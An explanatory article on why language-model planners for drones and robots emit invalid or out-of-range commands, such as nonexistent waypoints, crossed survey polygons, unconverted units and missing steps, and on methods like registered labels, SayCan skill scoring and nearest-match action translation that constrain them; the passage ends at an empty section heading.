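# Invalid and out-of-range outputs from language models that direct robots and drones, and how they are constrained

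## How a language model gives orders to a robot or drone

Robots and drones that take instructions in ordinary language usually run two kinds of software, a planner and a controller. The planner is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It turns a person's request into high-level instructions, such as to go to a place, survey a field, or pick up a cup. The controller is conventional software that carries out those instructions by steering the machine. The planner sometimes writes instructions that the controller can't use, such as ones that name a place nobody has registered, outline a search area whose sides cross, or set a height at which the drone may not fly. Engineers have built several layers of protection against such outputs, all of which depend on how the planner and controller divide the work and what passes between them.

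### A slow planner and a fast controller

ArduPilot, one of the two dominant open-source autopilots for drones, controls multicopters with four nested loops, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). The outermost loop compares the drone's position with its target 50 times a second, and the next corrects its velocity 100 times a second. The two innermost loops correct the drone's tilt and its rate of rotation, each 400 times a second, so each correction has to be ready in 2.5 milliseconds. PX4, the other dominant autopilot, has the same kind of nested loops, according to PX4's *Controller Diagrams*.

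General-purpose language models are far slower than that. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) measured how long a small one, Qwen2.5-3B, took to produce a flight command after receiving flight data as text. The averages ranged from about 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the task. The inner loops make 800 corrections in two seconds. A version of the model trained specially for the job answered in 95 to 144 milliseconds, during which the inner loops make some 40 to 60 corrections.

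There are reasons besides delay to keep the model out of the fast loop. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different control outputs, which makes a model's behaviour hard to evaluate. Models also make things up, and in a fast loop there is little to stop a made-up command from reaching the motors. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) therefore call the model once per mission. It writes a complete plan, a separate program sends the steps to a PX4 drone in order, and the model is called again only if a step fails. They tested the design on 108 requests in simulation and report patterns of behaviour rather than success rates. They acknowledge that if the target moves after the model has planned, the system notices only when a step fails.

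DroneServer, the system described in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), consults the model far more often. It returns the result of each command to the model, which then chooses the next one, roughly once a second. The model has no clock and handles no task with a real-time deadline. The stabilising loops run on the aircraft whether or not the network is up, so the drone stays steady in the air even if a reply arrives a few seconds late.

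Designers choose how much of the work above those loops to give the model. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale of five levels, from a model that only interprets the request to one that flies the aircraft by itself. The paper's own system is at the lowest level. The model works out from the pilot's words what kinds of place the mission needs, a map service supplies the coordinates, and ordinary algorithms handle the route, the path and the control. Ramos Silva and Burke put DroneServer at the fourth level, with a human safety pilot standing by. *Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 52 practitioners, who tended to think models suit support and decision assistance better than direct control of safety-critical drones.

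Some systems replace the separate planner and controller with a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a request directly into movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, treats Google's RT-2, from July 2023, as the turning point for this approach. RT-2's largest version managed one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Williams also reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer general-purpose model, can specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. Vision-language-action models developed since RT-2 can issue commands fast enough for a control loop, but Uysal and colleagues object that the models' possible actions are hidden in the network's weights, so nobody can list them or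 check them one by one. Most protections against invalid output need a discrete instruction to inspect, which the split between planner and controller provides.

### From tokens to instructions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The order `goto(WP4)` might come out as `goto`, `(`, `WP`, `4` and `)`. Because the model runs once for each token, longer orders take longer to write. Ramos Silva and Burke cite an onboard design in which a 14-billion-parameter model produces five or six tokens a second; at that speed an order of 30 tokens takes at least five seconds. The output is text, which another program has to read before the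 robot or drone can act on it.

Much of that text specifies places. A waypoint is a position to which the machine should travel, and the model can give it as a registered name, such as WP4, or as coordinates. Names only work for places somebody has entered beforehand, while coordinates can specify any position. But coordinates are ambiguous without a frame of reference, since a height of 20 m could be measured from the take-off point or from sea level. The *Command Protocol* of MAVLink, the standard protocol for sending commands to drones, provides a field that states which frame a position uses. An autopilot that ignores this field and uses another frame is in error. Ramos Silva and Burke gave the model separate commands for different frames, because a wrong guess endangers the flight.

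A region is an area to search, cross or avoid. It can also be given as a registered name, but more often it is given as a polygon, a list of corners that software connects in the order listed.

Skills are ready-made behaviours that the planner calls by name, with a few values filled in. Given the request "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", Uysal and colleagues' planner produced `takeoff(5)` followed by `forward(3)`. Its plans were most reliable for requests like this, because each number has an obvious slot in a skill call.

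An order contains waypoints, regions and skills, and designers also have to choose the format the model writes it in. Many ask for JSON, a text format made of named fields and values, and describe the permitted fields in a schema. The order above might read `{"skill": "goto", "target": "WP4"}`. In tool calling, which builds on this, the developer describes each available function to the model in JSON, the model replies with a function name and its values, and a program runs the function and returns the result to the model.

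Google's *Task orchestration*, a tutorial for its robotics models, shows the whole cycle with a pretend robot arm. The model is given two functions, `move` and `setGripperState`, and calls them nine times to put a blue block into an orange bowl. The schema requires the coordinates of `move` to be whole numbers but sets no upper or lower limit, so a target far beyond the arm's reach would satisfy it. The tutorial's loop also returns "success" to the model after every call, even one to a function it does not recognise. This is harmless with a pretend arm, but with a real one the model would continue planning after a failed call as if the arm had moved.

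A model has the most freedom when it writes a short program instead of a list of steps, because a program can repeat a step or react to a sensor reading. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a description of a drone's commands and, with no special training, turns "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoint commands. Free-form programs are slow to write, so TypeFly, a system described in the same review, restricts the model to MiniSpec, a tiny drone language with basic commands such as takeoff, move, rotate and sense. This cut writing time to less than half a second, about a tenth of what unrestricted code took.

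Language models can now control complicated machines by writing code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded in every toy piano and abacus episode, but all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

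Language models that direct drones most commonly write one output and have no further part in the flight. Ramos Silva and Burke read the implementation sections of 22 earlier systems and found this arrangement in 12 of them, where the model produces a program, a mission file or an interpreted request. Five others kept the model in a loop but had it write free text or fixed JSON for the researchers' own software to interpret. Only three used tool calls, all in simulation.

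### What the controller can accept

Whatever its form, an order is useful only if it belongs to the valid action set, which is all the instructions the controller can accept and carry out in the present situation. This set changes from one second to the next, even though the list of skills stays the same throughout a flight.

Whether a command is valid depends partly on the machine. ArduPilot runs copters, planes, submarines and ground rovers, and its *Mission Commands* explains that each type supports only some of the commands MAVLink defines. The autopilot drops the rest. Validity also depends on what the machine is doing. Under the MAVLink protocol, a drone that is still busy with a long-running command should temporarily reject a second copy of it. Ramos Silva and Burke write that, without an explicit command for waiting, a model will send takeoff and goto in immediate succession, and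 the drone will fly into the ground before it has gained height. Both are good commands, but goto becomes valid only once takeoff has finished.

V(s) is the valid action set when the machine and its surroundings are in state s. A single instruction a is valid in that state if it belongs to V(s). For a plan with steps a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, s₀ is the starting state and sₖ is the state after step k. The plan is executable if every step aₖ belongs to V(sₖ₋₁), the valid action set after the previous step. Checking every step against the starting state instead would wrongly reject a goto that follows a takeoff, and would accept a plan that picks up two objects in a row with a single hand.

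An executable plan may still be wrong, because the definition of "executable" doesn't include what the operator wanted. A controller's acceptance doesn't show that the plan is right either. In MAVLink, "accepted" normally means only that the command is valid and that the autopilot will attempt it.

### Five questions to ask of an output

An output can go wrong in several independent ways, and it helps to ask about them separately:

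1. Does it parse?
2. Do the things it names exist?
3. Are its numbers in range?
4. Can the machine do it in the present state?
5. Is it what the operator asked for?

An output parses if software can read it as an instruction of the expected form, with no missing bracket or field and no word where a number belongs. Each waypoint, object and skill is then looked up in the system's records to check that it exists. Range checks cover limits on single numbers, such as a maximum height, and rules that several numbers, such as the coordinates of a polygon's corners, must satisfy together.

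Plans that look sensible often include an action that the robot's current state doesn't allow. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) tested model-written plans in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, and some failed at the first step. Some plans began by picking something up without first establishing that the robot's hand was empty. Others called for work at a table before any step had moved the robot there.

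Ordinary code can answer the first four questions if it has an accurate list of places and skills and an up-to-date record of the machine's state. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) used a similar method for agents that move objects between bins. It applied fixed rules to label each error in the logs, from output in the wrong format to a bin the agent could not reach, without a human or second model.

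Checking whether a plan matches the request is harder, because the code has no record of the operator's intention. A valid but wrong plan passes the checks but does not do what the operator asked. *Prime the search* (2025) found plans in which every action was feasible but the goal went unmet, and counts them separately from plans that break a precondition. *MemPlan* (2026), which uses a language model to translate between text-based simulations and a formal planner, gives an idea of how often this happens. In its three test environments, 20%, 28% and 14% of translation errors were commands that the simulation could execute but that did not correspond to the intended action.

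### An invented example: the survey drone

Suppose a small drone surveys farmland. Its operator has registered six waypoints, WP1 to WP6, and WP4 is beside a barn. A geofence, a boundary in software that the vehicle may not cross, surrounds the take-off point at a distance of 100 m. The drone may fly at heights of 5 to 30 m, and the planner can call four skills: takeoff, goto, survey and land. The drone is on the ground, ready to fly, when the operator asks it to go to the barn, survey the field next to it from 20 m, and land. The model returns this plan, with corners in metres east and north of the take-off point:

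```
takeoff(height=20)
goto(WP9)
survey(corners=[(10,10), (50,50), (50,10), (10,50)], height=200)
land()
```

The plan parses. Every line names a real skill and fills in the expected values, and the steps come in a workable order.

`goto(WP9)` fails the existence check because the register ends at WP6. The height of 200 m fails the range check because the limit is 30 m.

The fault in the polygon is less obvious. All four corners lie within the geofence, the farthest about 71 m from take-off, so checking each corner separately would not reveal it. But the drone's software joins the corners in the order given, and the side from (10,10) to (50,50) crosses the side from (50,10) to (10,50). The resulting outline is a bow tie that covers half of the intended square. Listing (50,10) before (50,50) would produce the square. This also counts as a range fault, because the four corners together break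 a rule even though each number is acceptable.

If the model had drawn the square correctly and kept to 20 m, but written `goto(WP2)` instead of `goto(WP9)`, the plan would pass the first four questions because WP2 exists and the drone can reach it. The drone would then head for the wrong end of the farm.

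## Why language models write instructions that cannot be carried out

The planner in the survey-drone example named a waypoint that didn't exist, set a height above the limit and outlined a bow tie instead of a square. Such faults have several causes. Better language models avoid some of these faults, but others occur because the model never received the information it needed.

### Familiar names that the machine does not have

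A language model writes whatever is likely to follow the text so far. After `goto(WP`, any digit is a reasonable continuation, since long missions have many waypoints. Without a list of the registered waypoints in the prompt, the model can only guess. Listing them, WP1 to WP6, makes the digits 1 to 6 far more likely, but 9 still has a nonzero probability. Either way, nothing checks that the waypoint exists while the model is writing its name, unless the designers have added a step to do so.

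Models can call an object by its familiar name even when the prompt uses a different one. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a written description of a simulated home and a task, and asked for the task's goal in machine-readable form. In one test they renamed the objects, so that a washing machine became a "washer" and soap became "detergent". Models sometimes still used the usual names, and a program that matches names exactly can't find objects under those names. The share of objects in the models' answers that weren't in the description rose from 1.5% to 8.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from zero to 3.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

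Language models produce likely text, which also omits details that people leave unsaid. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on household tasks. For "serve a meal", every model gave the goal as a chicken on the table instead of a chicken on a plate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the everyday phrase "put the chicken on the table". The chicken and the table both exist, so checking that the named objects exist would not reveal the mistake.

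### Values that nobody supplied

Many skills have optional fields that the operator's request doesn't mention. Suppose the survey skill accepts a speed, and the drone can fly at up to 15 metres a second. The operator says nothing about speed, and the model writes:

```
survey(corners=[(10,10), (50,10), (50,50), (10,50)], height=20, speed=25)
```

When a request doesn't specify a speed and the field is optional, the model can leave it out and the controller will use its default. But field names are very often followed by values in the text models learn from, so a made-up number is a likely continuation. A range check catches the invented speed only if it falls outside the allowed range. Required fields are riskier still, because the model has to fill them in even when the request gives no basis for a value.

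Asking the operator or refusing would be better, but models often do neither. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 unsolvable tasks for general tool-using agents, some of them made by removing information that the task needed. GPT-5 refused 40% of the tasks with missing information, Gemini 3 Pro 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%. These agents work with software tools and not robots, but in both cases the plan needs a value that the model doesn't have.

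### Coordinates, units and frames of reference

A language model writes coordinates digit by digit, the same way it writes words. It doesn't draw the shape or measure the distances unless it works through the geometry in text or runs a program. For example, if it lists a square's corners in reading order (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right), software that connects them in that order will draw a crossed bow-tie shape instead of a square.

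*Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2025) used GPT-4o to plan missions for a wheeled robot in a pistachio orchard. The model received a schema of the robot's actions and a map file with the positions of the trees. It handled all five requests that needed no spatial reasoning, including one with five nested conditions, but failed five of the six that needed spatial reasoning.

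Two of the failed requests asked for a route around the four corners of the plot, one by referring to the corners of the rectangle and the other by using compass directions. Both routes came close but did not match the request. The only spatial request counted as a success was to sample as many trees as possible within 100 m, and that plan covered trees spanning only about 17 m. Every plan followed the schema and every route was feasible, so a plan can pass a schema check and still get the geometry wrong. The study was small, with eleven requests to one model from 2024.

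Fine positioning is hard for language models. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on directing a simulated robot arm by writing seven whole numbers, such as `[57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1]`. The first three give the gripper's position on a scale of 0 to 100, the next three give its orientation on a scale of 0 to 120, and the last opens or closes it. The simulator rejects numbers outside these ranges. GPT-4o did best, completing 28.9% of the tasks, and its most common error was an inaccurate gripper pose. A range check can't detect a pose that is within range but puts the gripper beside the object.

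A model can write a wrong command by copying a number from a request without converting its unit. If the operator of the survey drone asks for a height of 65 feet and the model writes `height=65`, the controller interprets this as 65 m and rejects it because the limit is 30 m. If the operator asks for 15 feet and the model writes `height=15`, the validator accepts the value and the drone flies at 15 m, more than three times the requested height. The validator would reject the correct conversion, 4.6 m, because the drone's minimum height is 5 m.

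A number can be paired with the wrong frame of reference for directions as well as heights. "Ten metres left of the barn" means different places to someone facing the barn and someone standing in its doorway looking out. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboBench* that models often fail to reason under different frames of reference. On their questions about the robot's viewpoint, the best of 18 models answered 54% correctly, compared with 79% for people.

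### Losing track of the state

A household robot receives the request to put a cup on a shelf, and its planner writes:

```
goto(shelf)
place(cup, shelf)
```

Both skills exist, and so do the cup and the shelf, but the robot never picked up the cup, so its hand is empty at the second step. The request didn't mention picking anything up because people take that for granted. A conventional planning program keeps a record of the world and updates it after each step. A language model has to work out the current state from the text so far, and it can write a fluent next step without doing that.

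Li and colleagues measured how common this is. They had models write action sequences for two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, then ran the sequences and sorted the errors into seven classes. Tasks take about 9 steps on average in VirtualHome and about 15 in BEHAVIOR. The figures below are percentages of plans for GPT-4o and for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

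| Result | What it means | GPT-4o, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, VirtualHome | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Software cannot read the output | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Hallucinated name | The object or action does not exist | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong argument count | An action has too few or too many objects | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Missing step | Taking something from a closed box | 15.1 | 36.0 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
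| Wrong order | The steps come in an unworkable sequence | 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Affordance error | The object does not allow the action | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Additional step | Opening a box that is already open | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Executable plan | Every step runs | 81.3 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| Goal reached | The plan also does the task | 71.5 | 47.0 | 65.2 | 81.0 |

Missing steps were the largest class of error in all four columns. Some plans had a sitting or lying character walk without first standing up. Longer plans fail more often because each step is another chance for error. If errors at each step were independent, GPT-4o's 53% on BEHAVIOR would correspond to getting about 96% of steps right, compared with about 98% on VirtualHome, where plans are shorter.

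The last two rows separate invalid plans from plans that are valid but wrong. Between 6% and 10% of all plans ran to the end without reaching the goal. These results are for models from 2024 and are now useful mainly for showing the classes of error and the contrast between the two models.

### Missing or mistaken perception

Li and colleagues gave the models they tested a correct written description of the scene, but a real robot has to get its description from cameras and other sensors. If the planner mistakes a black folder for a laptop, it will write `pick_up(laptop)` in a room that has no laptop.

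*EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gave models first-person images with no description of the scene and recorded how often attempted interactions, such as picking up an object, succeeded. GPT-4o's attempts succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 97% for people and 3% for actions chosen at random. Models described objects that weren't there and overlooked small ones such as keys. They also tried to pick up the same object repeatedly, so poor state tracking accounts for some of the failures.

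How much a model needs camera images depends on the task. When Yang and colleagues removed the images from GPT-4o's input, its success rate at navigating to an object fell from 57.7% to 17.4%, but its success rate on one set of household tasks rose slightly, from 56.3% to 58.0%. The household tasks came with a list of valid actions and written feedback, which gave the model most of the information it needed.

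Luo and colleagues found something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.4. It scored 73.7 out of 100 on long plans without images of the scene and 70.9 with them. On indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", it scored 38.5 without images and 50.8 with them. A model can evidently write a respectable plan for a clear request without images of the room, so a good-looking plan is poor evidence that it is based on what is there. The scoring compares each plan with a human-annotated reference, and human volunteers scored only 54.5, so the scores reflect agreement with the reference as well as good planning.

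### Requests that nobody could carry out

Sometimes the request itself can't be carried out. If the operator asks the drone for a survey from 50 m, the model can write `height=50`, which the validator will reject, or `height=30`, which the validator will accept although the operator asked for something else. The best response is to tell the operator that the drone can't fly that high.

In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced everything in the scene description with objects from an unrelated scene. A model might be told to put soap in a washing machine when the description listed only a table and a plate. The correct response was to give no goal. In VirtualHome, 37.6% of the objects that Llama 3.3 70B named were absent from the scene, that model's highest rate in any test. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6.0%. Rates remained high after the models received feedback and a chance to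 correct themselves.

A model can also give a wrong instruction that names only objects that are present. When the task was to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, models sometimes turned on the shower instead. The shower exists and has a switch, so the instruction would pass the first four questions to ask of an output.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, how often a model refused an impossible task depended on why the task was impossible. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements and 75% of tasks where the researchers had removed a necessary tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of the contradictory tasks but only 16% of those with a missing tool. A missing tool is like a skill that a robot lacks, because in both cases the planner has to detect that nothing on its list will do the job.

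### Action hallucination and plan hallucination

Researchers often call all of these faults hallucinations, but they define the word differently. Chakraborty and colleagues define a hallucination as an output that mentions an object that is not in the scene or a state that no object can have. Their definition covers `goto(WP9)` but not an instruction to place a cup that the robot never picked up.

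In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) define an action hallucination as an action that would violate physical or environmental constraints if the machine carried it out. They write this as f(s, a) = 0, where s is the state and a is the action, and set f(s, a) = 1 for actions that respect the constraints. Because these models choose actions partly at random, they also define a rate H(s), the probability that the model produces an action hallucination in state s.

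For a plan with steps a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, let G be the set of states in which the task is done, with sₖ again the state after step k. The plan is sound if it meets two conditions:

- f(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) = 1 for every step k
- sₙ belongs to G

A plan hallucination is any plan that fails at least one of these conditions, including a plan with an impossible step and a plan that runs without error but ends in the wrong place. The first condition resembles the one for an executable plan, but the valid action set depends on what the controller can accept, while f depends only on what is true of the world. For example, a drone whose map lacks a new power line may accept an order to fly through the line's position, even though f is 0 for that order.

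If a request is impossible, no plan can satisfy both conditions, so every plan counts as a hallucination. Soh and Lim mostly consider tasks that have a solution. Their definitions therefore don't measure whether a model refuses when it should.

Soh and Lim also prove that some robot models must produce action hallucinations. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. Many vision-language-action models turn random noise into a movement through a continuous function, so small changes in the noise cause small changes in the movement. If some noise leads left and some leads right, some noise in between leads into the island. More training data doesn't remove the problem. The proof doesn't apply to a planner that writes text, because the planner can choose "left" or "right" with nothing in between. Soh and Lim suggest making this kind of discrete choice before generating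 the movement.

### How benchmarks count invalid actions

Yang and colleagues count invalid actions while the model is working. The model writes a plan of one or more actions, and the simulator tries them in order. If an action is invalid, the simulator reports the error and may include the reason, for example that the robot is already holding something. The model then plans again from the current state. The run fails if the model produces more than 10 invalid actions, reaches the step limit, or returns an empty plan because it has wrongly judged the task complete. The step limit is 30 for household tasks, 20 for navigation and 15 for the robot arm.

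The cap on invalid actions is there to save computing time, not for safety. A model can make ten invalid attempts and still succeed, so the success rate alone doesn't show how often it produced an invalid action. Removing the feedback lowered success on basic household tasks by 10% for GPT-4o and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers also examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs. In the household tasks, missing steps accounted for 23% of errors and invalid actions for 22%. In another 17%, the model failed to notice earlier mistakes in the record of past actions, and in 13% it stopped too early.

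Luo and colleagues sorted planning failures on their benchmark into four types:

- Execution errors made up 45%. Despite the name, these are faults in the plan, such as a missing step or the wrong function.
- Common-sense errors, in which the plan breaks a physical or spatial constraint, made up 25%.
- Identification errors, such as confusing two objects or filling in a wrong value, made up 24%.
- Output in the wrong format made up 6%.

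The shares are only rough, because they come from representative cases rather than a count of every failure. But they fit earlier results from Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4o rarely wrote unreadable output and often left out a step.

The newest models score better on planning, although the measurements don't break failures down as clearly. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) scores models on several aspects of planning for robots, including whether plans are executable. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 overall, up from 37.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A much smaller model specially trained in cause and effect scored 45.3, which suggests that the right training can matter as much as size.

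### Which causes better models remove

Errors in format and naming are the most likely to be fixed. In 2024, GPT-4o wrote readable plans at least 99% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no absent objects when the scene matched the task. But progress has been uneven. On VirtualHome, o1-preview hallucinated names in 11.5% of plans, compared with 2.0% for the older GPT-4o.

Models also keep track of state better when they reason better. On BEHAVIOR, the rate of missing steps was 36% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1-preview, though on VirtualHome it fell only from 15% to 12%. Geometry should improve too, because the model in the orchard failures had the information it needed. The map file contained the positions of the trees, so a model could have calculated the corners by writing a short program. A model also has the information it needs to convert units when the request uses feet and the schema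 uses metres.

Even a model that reasons perfectly has to guess the unit if neither the request nor the schema states it. It also cannot know that someone deleted a waypoint after the software built the prompt, or that a gate outside the camera's view is locked. Sometimes only the operator knows what a request means. Zuzuárregui and Carpin asked GPT-4o for "2 pictures of nearby trees", meaning one picture of each of two trees, and it kept planning two pictures of the same tree. It planned the mission correctly once they asked for two different trees. A better model might guess their meaning more often, but the original request allows both readings.

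A better model can deal with missing information by recognising the gap and then asking, refusing or finding out. Newer models are not reliably better at recognising it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 40% of tasks with missing information and GPT-4o refused 39%, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 43%, down from 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at noticing a missing tool, which GPT-4o caught only 30% of the time. A missing tool is easier to notice because the model can compare the task with the list of tools in its prompt.

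Finding missing information can take physical skill as well as judgement. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory where the facts a robot needs, such as the concentration of an acid, are neither in the instructions nor visible. The model has to set up an experiment with a robot arm and read the instruments through cameras. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of seven current systems, succeeding in 41.4% of 35 tasks. When the researchers carried out every physical operation for the model on five of the tasks, three systems that had succeeded at most 20% of the time succeeded at least 70% of the time. Much of these systems' failure on those tasks was therefore due to poor control of the arm rather than poor reasoning.

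## Letting the model choose only from known places and skills

Many of these errors disappear if the planner writes only registered names, or labels, and ordinary code looks up the coordinates. *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that works this way in a university building. Its map stores coordinates for laboratories, lifts and pantries, and the model sends the robot to one of them with a `goto` command and a name such as `"pantry"`. Labels can also stand for regions, such as the warehouse zones in *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026).

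Suppose the operator of the survey drone registers the field next to the barn as `barn_field`, with its corners in the right order. The planner can then write:

```
survey(region=barn_field, height=20)
```

The model can no longer cross the polygon's sides or measure the corners from the wrong starting point. The person who registers the field can still make those mistakes, but can check the outline on a map before the drone flies. The model can still give any number for the height, unless the designers limit it to a few fixed settings such as low, medium and high.

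Lee, Park and Kim (2026), in *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP*, tested both kinds of output in a simulated warehouse. When told that there was a fire and to go to the tool for it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each picked the fire extinguisher's stored waypoint in all 30 trials. When told to go to the smallest room, they had to work out a position from an image of the map, and succeeded in 26 and 28 of 30 trials respectively. They sometimes mistook a corridor for a room or misjudged a room's size. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't due only to the labels. The perfect score also depended on the extinguisher being in the records.

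Putting the labels in the prompt doesn't force the model to use them. In *LLM-Guided Decentralized Exploration with Self-Organizing Robot Teams*, Kawashima, Ikejima and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of map cells and asked it to choose one on the edge of the explored area. If its answer wasn't on the edge, their software prompted it again, up to five times, before choosing a cell by a conventional method. Other systems leave the final selection to software, so the result is always on the list.

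### Scoring every skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a one-armed kitchen robot with a repertoire of 551 skills. The model doesn't write the plan. Instead, the software takes each skill's description, such as "pick up the sponge", and computes how probable the model finds that text as the next step. It multiplies this by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed in the robot's present state:

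score = p(description | request) × p(success | state)

The product is based on the assumption that a skill that succeeds helps with the request with the probability the language model gives it, and that a skill that fails doesn't help at all. The second factor comes from a separate network, which the researchers trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts for a skill is the skill's chance of success. When the robot's camera shows an empty room, every "pick up" skill gets a low value.

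Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the sponge is on a table across the room. With invented numbers, two of the skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Go to table | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge highest, but the robot can't reach it, so the software chooses "go to table". It adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. Now that the robot is at the table, its chance of picking up the sponge might be 0.8, and the software would probably choose that skill. The cycle ends when "done" gets the highest score. The website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case in which the model rated picking up a sponge highest and the success estimate changed the choice to finding one.

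On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, and the robot carried out the task 74% of the time. Without the success estimate, the share of correct sequences fell to 67%. The estimate made the largest difference on 11 requests that tested whether the system accounted for the current state, for instance by starting with part of the task already done. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the estimate and 18% without it. A fixed list excludes skills the robot doesn't have, but a separate check is needed to track which of the listed skills it can use now.

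The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors, and the success estimates caused the other 35%. On long tasks, the model often chose "done" too early, after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

Scoring whole descriptions also tends to favor shorter ones, because a description's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) avoids this bias by labeling each option with a letter and having the model choose a letter.

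### Matching free text to the nearest permitted action

Another method lets the model write freely, then replaces each step with the most similar permitted action. A second model, an embedding model, turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way.

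In *Dobby*, Stark, Chun and colleagues (2023) used this method for a robot that gives tours of a university laboratory. They stored the coordinates of ten destinations, and their software turned each one into a "go to" action. GPT-4 writes a plan as a list of phrases, and the software matches each phrase to the action with the most similar title. If the best match falls below a threshold, the software sends GPT-4 an error message and prompts it again. After repeated failures, it sends GPT-4 a message that the robot can't do the task, so that GPT-4 can explain this to the visitor.

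Dobby also checks whether the matched actions can run in the order given. It repeatedly takes the first remaining action whose preconditions hold. If a plan has the robot pick up two objects with one hand, this can reorder the actions so that the robot delivers the first object before picking up the second. If no remaining action can run, the robot tells the visitor that it can't do the task. All 22 participants preferred Dobby to a scripted guide, but the study doesn't measure how often the matching chose the right action.

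In VirtualHome, translating a model's free text in this way makes many more of its plans executable, but human judgements show a trade-off between executability and correctness. A replacement step can be executable but mean something different from the original. If the model writes "wipe up the spill" and the list has no wiping action, the nearest match might be "pick up the cloth", which can be executed but leaves the floor wet.

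Ahn and colleagues compared nearest-match translation with SayCan on the same 101 requests. It produced a correct sequence for 74% of them, compared with 67% for scoring without success estimates and 84% for the full SayCan system. It was correct on 100% of the requests that spelled out the action, but on only 36% of those that depended on the current state. It also does not produce a probability for each option, which SayCan multiplies by a success estimate.

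### Ranking a list of places to explore

In an unmapped building, where there are no registered labels to choose from, the robot can build a list of frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space, as it moves. Uno, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *LGR*, had a language model rank frontiers by how likely each direction was to lead to an object such as a red chair. They argue that models are better at comparing places than at giving each one an absolute value.

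In this scheme, a frontier with rank r scores 1/r, which the software can multiply by a weight w that falls with distance. Suppose the model ranks a distant doorway first and a nearby corridor second, with weights of 0.4 and 0.9. The doorway scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the corridor 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, so the robot tries the corridor first. The software can also add together scores from different viewpoints.

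Uno and colleagues kept the list short because they observed that ranking quickly became unreliable as it grew, although they give no figures. At each stop the robot takes eight pictures, 45 degrees apart, and the model ranks the eight directions. The software then picks a frontier at random within the top-ranked direction. In three simulated homes, with 100 target objects in each, this method scored 0.426, 0.359 and 0.335 on a measure that combines success with the directness of the route. Choosing frontiers at random scored 0.366, 0.338 and 0.324. The gain is small in two of the three homes, perhaps partly because the choice within a direction is still random.

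### Lists that are out of date or too long

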